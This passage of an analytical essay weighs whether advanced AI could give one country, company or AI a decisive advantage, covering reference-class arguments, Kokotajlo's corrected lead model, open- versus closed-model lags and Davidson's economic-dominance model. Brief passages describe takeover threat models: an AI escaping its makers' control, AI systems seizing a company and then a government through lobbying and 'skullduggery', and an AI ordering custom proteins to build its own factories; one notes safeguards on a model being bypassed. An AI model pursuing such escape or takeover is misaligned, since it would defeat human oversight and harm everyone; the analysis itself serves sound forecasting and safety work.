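The phrase "outside view" has since spread well beyond reference classes. Kokotajlo had studied the research on good forecasters and urged people to use the outside view much more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked them to stop using the phrase. He listed things he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend line, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to experts or markets, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when AI will arrive was on both this list and his list of inside views. He felt that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, and that in the rest people were relying on the good reputation of a method they were not using.

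Kokotajlo suggested that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and name the actual method instead. To him, an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since it may rest on very few cases and weaker similarities. All four comparisons with AI are analogies by that definition, and so is Hanson's series of growth modes. One reviewer of the post agreed that calling Hanson's argument an outside view overstated its strength, but kept using the phrase because it separates reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. Another reviewer thought the ban was too absolute and had made some conversations worse.

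Analogies can suggest causes to look for, but no experimental record justifies preferring them to a good causal argument.

### Who counts as one actor

People who agree on which events to compare may still be counting different kinds of winner. In the rise of humans, the winner was a species whose members fought each other throughout. In the agricultural revolution, it was a way of life that spread among peoples who had never heard of one another. In the Industrial Revolution, Hanson counts a region, Western Europe. Only the bomb monopoly belonged to a single state, whose government could make decisions for the whole.

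Hanson claims that first movers gain less each time, but the first movers he compares also get smaller, which weakens the claim. At the Jane Street debate in 2011, he said that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being where the Industrial Revolution began but did not take over the world, and that Northern Europe came closer to doing so. For farming, he described a roughly even split between farmers who spread out and locals who copied them and intermarried. For humans, he said that one group displaced all the rest. The first mover is thus a species, then a scattered population of farmers, then one city. A city has far more outsiders to overcome than a species does, so it would probably gain less even if nothing else had changed.

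The decline is much harder to see if we compare actors of similar size. No single band of early humans, farming village or industrial city ruled all the others. At the level of whole regions, Europeans gained control of more land in the nineteenth century than any group of farmers did in so short a time. Ancient DNA from Europe also counts against Hanson's even split for farming.

Of the four winners, only the United States could have decided whether to use a decisive strategic advantage, and it probably never had one during its monopoly. So none of the four cases is a clear example of what people fear from AI, which is one decision maker controlling everybody else. The rise of humans comes closest in how complete the victory was, and the bomb monopoly comes closest in having a single decision maker.

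### Comparing causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky both came close to a better way of using the four cases, which is to base the forecast on a fact about AI more than on which list AI belongs on. In December 2008, Hanson wrote that he expected growth to jump worldwide rather than in one place, unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than like those in farming and industry. Yudkowsky addressed the same barriers in 2011, when he said that AI projects resembled separate species because each mostly wrote its own code and used little of what the others had learned, a claim that anyone can check against current projects.

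The table compares the cases on four features that affect whether a leader can gain sole control. Response time is how long rivals need to copy the advance or protect themselves against it.

| | Can the leader keep it secret? | Lead compared with rivals' response time | Does the leader need others' inputs? | Does it replace people or equip them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Not for long | Europe and America responded within decades, China and India too late | Yes: raw materials, suppliers and customers | Equips most workers, replaces some |
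| Farming | No, anyone can look at a field | Foragers often had generations, but few in Europe changed | Very few, apart from land | Equips those who adopt it, displaces many who don't |
| Rise of humans | No need, since apes could not copy it | Far longer, as apes had no useful response | None from other apes | Replaces rivals |
| Atomic bomb | Partly: spies took the design | About equal: the Soviet Union needed four years | Uranium and scientists from abroad, but nothing from its rival | Equips a state |
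| AI in 2026 | Partly: methods spread, but companies can guard finished models | Months for copying a model, years for building new defenses | Yes: chips, electricity, data and customers | Mostly equips people so far, but could replace them |

AI does not match any of the other rows. Its dependence on suppliers resembles that of the Industrial Revolution, and its partial secrecy resembles that of the atomic bomb. If machines come to do all work better than people, AI's entry in the last column will resemble the one for the rise of humans. Response time is the hardest entry to score, because copying a model and defending against it take very different amounts of time.

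A forecaster can also see which entries would have to change for a single actor to win. Yudkowsky's 2013 report includes a scenario in which an AI stops needing suppliers. It learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses those proteins to build its own tiny factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no such factories followed, so prediction was evidently not enough by itself. A much more capable AI might manage the remaining steps, but whether it could is a question for chemists and engineers that the history of farming doesn't help answer.

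### How much the choice of comparison matters

As a purely illustrative example, suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a single dominant actor is 2 percent if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, 2 percent if it is like the agricultural revolution, 30 percent if it is like the atomic bomb and 90 percent if it is like the rise of humans. The forecaster then gives each comparison a weight, multiplies each chance by its weight and adds the results.

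| Comparison | Chance of a single dominant actor | First weight | Adds (points) | Second weight | Adds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 2% | 50% | 1.0 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Farming | 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Atomic bomb | 30% | 20% | 6.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
| Rise of humans | 90% | 10% | 9.0 | 30% | 27.0 |
| Total | | 100% | about 16% | 100% | 34% |

Moving 20 points of weight from industry to the rise of humans doubles the total, while moving them to farming would leave it unchanged because industry and farming have the same chance. More than half of the original total comes from the comparison with the smallest weight. Even a forecaster who put 91 percent on industry and 9 percent on the rise of humans would get about 10 percent.

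The definition of an actor matters just as much. The 90 percent for the rise of humans makes sense only if a whole species, or AI systems as a class, can count as one actor. If an actor must be a state, a company or a single AI, no actor won in the rise of humans. A forecaster who changed that entry to zero would get about 7 percent with either set of weights. Two people could therefore agree about history and every weight and still give answers of 7 and 34 percent.

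Kokotajlo criticizes people who add up several methods using intuitive weights and think that forecasting research supports this. He says it does not, and admits that he used to do it himself. A weighted sum can show which assumptions an answer depends on, but it is a poor way to produce the answer. It also assumes that AI will be entirely like one of the four cases. This leaves out an AI that its owner could hide as effectively as a weapon and that could replace people as completely as people replaced their rivals, a combination that no past event had.

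## Second disagreement: whether a lead grows or shrinks when progress speeds up

In the nineteenth century, a country gained little by getting a new machine six months before its rivals. If AI compresses decades of progress into a few years, a six-month lead could matter far more. But the followers would also be moving faster and could reach the same point sooner. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued for both views. In 2019 he claimed that a short lead could be enough for world domination, but he later found a mistake in that argument.

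### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's slogan that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then reasoned in four steps.

1. In the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world.
2. If AI is that era 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) should be enough.
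3. Leads of that length are common in technology today, and an AI project could plausibly keep one for several years.
4. So there is at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, will be able to take over the world.

He did not expect a human group to do it. He worried about an AI that had escaped its makers' control, and thought a project that did control its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

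For the first step, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. His main examples are ships and planes. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he means that a single new ship could have beaten all the old ones combined. Newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later, and eventually the British battleship Dreadnought did the same to its predecessors. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, he thinks only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones.

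The ships support the claim about 30 years, but they also show how hard it was to get that far ahead. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, the Gloire, in November 1859, and Britain launched its answer, the Warrior, thirteen months later. Britain's Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and its first German equivalent followed in October 1909. No great power was ever 30 years ahead of the others. Kokotajlo himself says the great powers kept each other in check because several of them were always close to the lead.

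Readers doubted that better weapons would have been enough. One thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its tanks. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have seized western Europe first. The same reader also cited Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons in 2001 dated from a war with the Soviet Union that had ended in 1989. The United States removed the Taliban government in about two months, but the Taliban were back in power twenty years later.

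Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from comparing large countries. A company that spends a hundred-thousandth of the world's income would presumably need a much longer lead. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had far less than that share of Mexico's resources when he landed in 1519, and controlled the country within about three years. But Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting, so his success is weak evidence of what technology can do by itself.

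### Hoarding ideas

One objection to the third step is that a leading project would need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo's model shows why this is wrong. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one. Suppose the rest of the world discovers and publishes 900 ideas while one project discovers 100 and publishes none. That project can now use 1,000 ideas and everyone else only 900, although it made only a tenth of the discoveries.

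Ideas get out in three ways: people leak them, spies steal them, and companies sell products that reveal them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little when research speeds up, because AI companies would still employ people and use much the same internet. He also expected one project to leak far less than Britain's whole economy had. And he thought the leader could go for years without selling anything, noting that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

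The point about money is the weaker one. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, a company that sells nothing will soon have much less to spend on chips than competitors that sell. Kokotajlo granted this in discussion, and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project. A company has an easier solution. It can sell a model's answers while keeping secret how it made the model, as the leading AI companies of 2026 do.

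In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet". The leader starts a year ahead of the next project, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He wrote that six months would then be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. By his own standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster, making the lead equivalent to at least 30 years.

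### Ideas and clock time

The bigger mistake was in the model. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A lead in ideas is the number of discoveries that only the leader has. A lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

He compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars speeding up one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but the car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year and the leader is a year ahead. When the follower has 100 ideas, the leader has 200. A year later the follower has 200 and the leader has 400, and a year after that they have 400 and 800. The gap in ideas doubles every year,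 but the follower stays exactly one year behind.

Real projects also learn from public research. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from outside, the follower benefits equally from most of what speeds the leader up. For example, suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead when progress speeds up, and both projects begin to receive 900 public ideas a year. The leader adds 100 a year of its own and the follower adds 50. After three years the lead has grown to 250 ideas, but the follower now gains 950 a year and needs only about three months to gain 250. Before the speedup, when each project gained 100 ideas a year, a lead of 100 ideas was equal to a year of the follower's progress.

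The same distinction undoes the third step of the 2019 argument, that a project could plausibly keep a long enough lead for several years. Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, but it is much harder to keep than he had assumed. The table starts with an industrial era that produces 100 ideas a year.

| | 100 ideas a year | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
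| Time the leader gains from 100 hoarded ideas | 1 year | about 5 weeks | under 4 days |
| Lead needed for conquest, in time | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Lead needed for conquest, in ideas | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The required lead gets shorter in years, but it is still 3,000 ideas. Kokotajlo had shortened the required lead without shortening projects' actual leads. He concluded that, for a project that makes only a small share of all discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

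Kokotajlo therefore recommended leaving the 2019 essay out of a collection of that year's best posts. A reader thought its main claim still held. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive strategic advantage was still possible in a gradual takeoff, but said the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the more acceleration works against any one leader.

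### What survives the correction

A dominant project could still emerge for two reasons Kokotajlo originally gave. First, research may be concentrated. He thinks a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably end up with a decisive advantage. Second, leaks may not speed up along with research.

The two points work together. If every secret gets out after a fixed time,

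lead in ideas = leader's discoveries per year × years each one stays secret

Suppose the leader makes 30 percent of the world's discoveries, and its rivals learn the ones it keeps secret only through leaks. In the middle column of the next table, each secret lasts a year, however fast research moves. In the last column, leaks speed up by the same factor as research.

| Discoveries a year, worldwide | Lead if secrets always last a year | Lead if leaks speed up too |
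|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 ideas | 30 ideas |
| 1,000 | 300 ideas | 30 ideas |
| 10,000 | 3,000 ideas | 30 ideas |

With secrets that last a year, the leader reaches 3,000 ideas only when progress is a hundred times faster. At ten times the speed, it would have to keep each secret for ten years. So acceleration helps a leader who can keep secrets, but reaching 3,000 ideas takes either extreme acceleration or very good secrecy. It would be harder still if rivals rediscovered some of the ideas.

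Kokotajlo does not know whether slow leaks would be enough to outweigh the automatic shrinking. He says only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations. He also admits that his model assumes the connection between leads and conquest. A good test would be to check whether the number of years of lead needed for conquest fell as the world produced more ideas per year, but he had no such data. If later discoveries are harder to make or matter less than earlier ones, a lead of 3,000 ideas would not always give the same superiority.

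### Countries and companies

Christiano had disputed the 2019 essay on different grounds. He argued that a project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending to have more computing power than everybody else combined, and would be closer to a coalition of states than to a company. But he conceded that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and added that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. The concession surprised Kokotajlo, who quotes it in the review.

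This narrows the disagreement a good deal. A government can tax, classify research, stop exports and put several companies' researchers into one project, and each of these raises its share of discoveries or helps it keep its secrets longer. Christiano's view still rules out the small team in a basement and probably the single company. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined AI systems taking over a company, which would then take over the American government from within, through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than by war.

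### How far behind the followers are

People usually measure leads in AI by how long the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the independent researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days between each open model's release and that of the first public closed model with the same score on a combined index of many tests. He reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

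Such figures depend on the date chosen, because a lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. Lags at release show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Epoch AI has measured the average lag in both months and points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier estimate was 3 months, or around 7 points. Since January 2026, the average has been 4 months, or 8 points. Both figures rose slightly, whereas we would expect the same number of points to take less time to close if faster progress automatically shrank leads. However, the change is small enough to be noise.

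Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete half the time. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the best of them can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If both groups began doubling twice as fast, the lag would fall to 2.2 months if the ratio held steady, but the ratio would rise to about 3 if the lag did. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also estimates that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up with closed models in about 11 months, though few trends in AI are steady enough to extrapolate that far with confidence.

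Hacking is closer to the kind of power that Kokotajlo had in mind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in July 2026 that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed. Open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on AISI's tests, and the newest ones were 4 to 7 months behind. The best closed models were improving rapidly over the same period, so this is some evidence that acceleration can shorten a lead. But AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would match two large jumps that closed models made in April.

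Epoch AI published its answer in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model by then was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two models that had made the April jumps scored slightly higher, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165, and the best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

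Mythos Preview is the closest test so far of hoarding an AI capability. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that attackers could get around its safeguards with simple techniques at least 64 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. Restricting Mythos Preview still gave defenders a head start of months, but a determined leader would need a much longer one.

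All these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they leave out the gaps between the closed companies, which matter more for whether one of them comes to dominate. Those gaps looked small in October. Mantell and Stewart put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the general index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points lower. At Epoch AI's rate of 8 points for four months, that is a gap of about six weeks. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend.

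### Who is speeding up

Suppose a follower is four months behind. If both projects double their speed, the follower can reach the leader's current position in two months. But if only the leader doubles its speed, it does two years' worth of work in the next year, and the follower ends that year 16 months behind at its own pace. So whether the lead grows or shrinks depends largely on whether AI speeds up research everywhere or mainly at the company with the best AI.

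METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on one company. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its rough guess was that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

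Estimates of the speedup are very uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look bigger than it was. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but experiments that take an afternoon to set up still have to wait for training runs.

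METR's finding supports the view that AI can speed up its own development, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The finding alone does not show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because METR did not examine the other companies. The speedup is also far below those in Kokotajlo's argument, which starts at a tenfold speedup.

Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A leading company is therefore keeping ideas about how to speed up research secret, as Kokotajlo assumes in his model, although outsiders can't tell how useful those ideas are or how soon rivals will find them.

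At least one rival was gaining ground while Anthropic accelerated. Mantell and Stewart found that in October, Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the best models than at any time since February. It scored 166, nine points above Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September. Faster research at Google, more spending or both could explain the jump, so it does not show how widespread the acceleration is.

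### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public scores understate a company's lead if it keeps its best models to itself, as Raschka acknowledges. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's assessment to compare the models available to Anthropic's employees with those available to the public. Between late February and late September 2026, the average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the index. If those points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, the gap is roughly two and a half months. The best closed model would then be six or seven months ahead of the best open one, rather than the four months public scores show. This is an upper estimate, because the followers may have unreleased models too.

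Employees at OpenAI say that early access to its models matters. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, as writing that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that the team had moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was talking about products and had an incentive to praise the model. But if a private model does speed up work on its successor, the company starts the next round further ahead, and this feedback makes its lead grow.

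Companies could end up using new models privately for longer before releasing them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry about releasing their most powerful models at all. If a company withheld such a model from customers for safety but kept using it for research, the effect on its rivals would be the same as if it had hoarded the model to stay ahead. Rivals would also be unable to train their own models partly on its answers, which is one way of catching up.

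Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule against this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before that use. Competitors could then do their own research with the model before it helped build a stronger one, though they still would not know how the company trained it.

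## Third disagreement: whether the leader's gains spread to others

Hanson expects no single winner, mainly because people copy good ideas and trade with whoever has them. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on economic dominance, thinks that if a leading country could block the copying, its economy could grow until all the others combined were negligible by comparison. He leaves aside whether nuclear-armed rivals would let this happen.

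### How one economy could outgrow the others

According to Davidson's figures, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and at equal growth rates that ratio would be the same in a century.

Davidson expects this to change if machines learn to do physical as well as mental work, because a country could then spend its extra output on more machine workers. Growth would become superexponential, and the bigger economy would grow faster. He uses this formula:

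Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. This is Roodman's growth equation with B set to 1, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Suppose two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, k is 0.01 and t is in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
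| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 1.8% | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so a real economy would hit some limit before then. The smaller economy nearly doubles in absolute terms and stays exactly 50 years behind the larger one, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the highway ramp.

Davidson gives a more realistic case in a footnote. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3 percent. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and makes up over 99 percent of the two countries' combined output.

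All this depends on growth becoming superexponential, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. With Roodman's lower, historical estimate of B, about 0.55, the larger economy would still extend its lead, but more slowly.

### Why the leader needs half the world

The example assumes that the two countries don't trade. If they do, they share the inputs to growth, and Davidson thinks the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it didn't trade while all the other countries traded with each other, it would face a bloc three times its size and would fall behind. A country that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output, or belong to a bloc that does.

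Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way above half, because a country that would shrink to insignificance without trade can't demand very favorable terms. Once above half, the United States could demand them, since it would win even if the talks failed.

He says the United States and its allies together already pass the test. His rounded figures are 25 percent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which add up to 50.5 percent. Other allies such as South Korea would add a little, but without them the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

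### Reworking the estimate from Britain

Davidson also thinks AI could lift the United States by itself above half of world output. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from 25 percent to about 70 percent. His footnotes explain that he multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight, rather than the American share. That ratio is 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, which gives the United States 73 percent of the total. The same method takes China from 20 percent to 67 percent.

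Multiplying odds is reasonable, and it hardly changes the British figure, because shares and odds are nearly equal when they are small. The dates are a bigger problem, because Davidson measures Britain's rise from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before there were any steam-powered factories. The table shows the projection recalculated from the estimates in Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*.

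| Period | Britain's share of world output | Rise in British output relative to the rest of the world | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 1.1% to 9.0% | 8.6-fold | 74% |
| 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3-fold | 53% |
| 1700–1913 | 2.9% to 8.2% | 3.0-fold | 50% |
| 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

Maddison has no figure for the 1760s, when the Industrial Revolution began, but the midpoint between his estimates for 1700 and 1820 would put the United States at about 45 percent, short of the 50 percent it needs.

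The two shares are also measured differently. Maddison adjusts for price differences between countries, while the 25 percent figure for the United States uses market exchange rates. With the price adjustment, the American share today is about 15 percent. Even the full 8.6-fold rise would take it only to 60 percent, and the rise from 1700 to 1870 would take it to 37 percent.

AI could be a bigger change than industry was. About half of Britain's gain after 1700 came from its population growing faster than the world's, and machine workers could multiply much faster than the British did. But the forecast then depends on what AI can do, and Britain's record adds little support.

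### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips are the clearest example. Their production depends on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be very expensive. He imagines every economy falling to a third of its size, in which case a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal.

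The reply works only if everyone suffers about equally. If the leader has 60 percent of world output and it alone loses two-thirds of that, it would have 20 percent of the original world output against the others' 40, and by Davidson's formula they would outgrow it.

Davidson himself described a stronger position for suppliers in a later discussion with Kokotajlo. If one company had a superintelligence six months before its rivals, ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait, and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it, bribing its staff to leave or outbidding it for parts. Davidson answered that such companies keep their most valuable data offline and in people's heads. ASML also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so even a superintelligence would need months to replace it, and with a six-month lead that delay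 could decide the outcome.

### What blocking the spread would take

Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. A leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly because they adopted what others had invented.

To stop this, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. When an American company sells a robot to a German one, both gain. Germany also learns something about making robots, which reduces America's future share of world output, but the seller has no reason to care about that. American companies would compete to make such sales, and Davidson expects many Americans to dislike a policy that impoverishes friendly democracies.

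AGI would make the sales even more tempting. The leading country would have plenty of cheap mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere, and mental work is most valuable when combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in existing German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany.

Germany could have the robots without getting most of the money, because the gains depend on who owns the technology and who can tax it. If one American company sold the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of them, and the German government could tax whatever anyone produced there. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonizers also built factories, mines and railroads on other people's land, and still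 dominated the people who lived there.

Davidson sees two ways a country might make the effort. A small group could seize power, run the government with obedient AI systems and block any sales it wanted to. Or the United States and its allies could extend today's controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely.

Members of such an alliance might worry about the precedent. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop them. He argues that coup plotters take similar risks and that AI might make promises enforceable. He finds two other reasons more convincing: an alliance might share an ideology that no part of it could use against the rest, and a single government can stop half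 of its own economy from breaking away.

The worry seems harder to dismiss for the alliance he has in mind, because by his figures the United States would make up 49.5 percent of it and would need only one partner's help to outgrow the rest.

### Does copying speed up as much as inventing?

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. He argues that secrets leak at a human pace, a claim he kept when he corrected his 2019 argument. If China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as before to take apart a Chinese product, work out how it was made and build their own version. Davidson asked why AI should speed up inventing more than copying, when a copier starts with extra clues.

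Suppose copying a product takes two years today. The table shows how much progress the leader makes in the meantime.

| Leader's speed | Copier's speed | Time to copy | Leader's progress, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2 years | 2 |
| 100 times | Normal | 2 years | 200 |
| 100 times | 10 times | about 10 weeks | 20 |
| 100 times | 100 times | about 1 week | 2 |

Kokotajlo turned out to be picturing human engineers copying a superintelligence's designs, while Davidson was picturing AI on both sides. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if other countries had equally good AI, but he expected them to be months behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind the leader still doesn't have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's research is running at 100 times normal speed.

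Davidson accepted that a six-month gap could be enormous in such a takeoff, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who are also much smarter and think four times as fast, and that copying could then be too slow. But followers might not have to rely on their own AI. If several American companies had nearly equal models, competition could lead one of them to sell German companies the AI they needed to copy American products.

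He also expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, which would let the followers' AI catch up. If building robots and factories would still take years at that point, the followers could join in. Kokotajlo expects construction to start before the software stops improving, and to go so fast that a leader with a six-month head start would soon have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity. He also thinks the leader would find ways to slow its rivals down.

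Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long the factories take compared with how long the lead lasts. Davidson estimated that the stock of machines would at first double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to only half a doubling. If the stock doubled every month, the same lead would amount to six doublings, or a factor of 64.

### A single company, and space

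Davidson thinks one company could outgrow the rest of the world, but probably won't. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the chips. That would give it nearly all of the world's mental work, but it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. He values all of that capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy.

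The company would therefore have to grow its own. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion. If it doubles once a year, it reaches only $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling very unlikely so soon after AGI. He later decided that the nine months should be counted from when AI software stops improving quickly. By then the company would have better AI for designing robots, which made the scenario more plausible to him. In the discussion he suggested a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital as more realistic. On those figures the capital would have to double about every 17 days to pass $400 trillion. A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, but a government would have strong reasons to stop it.

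A leader could also claim resources that nobody yet uses. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so Forethought suggests that whoever controlled the rest could have a far larger economy than any on Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the solar system, in which case space would not make it dominant, but it could still make an existing lead permanent. Followers can eventually catch up once technology reaches its limits and the leader stops growing, unless the leader already owns most of the available energy.

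Seizing the solar system would be hard to reconcile with international norms, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the question with two competing blocs. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower can't close it soon enough to matter. This is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, since Sytsma makes no claim about military or political control.

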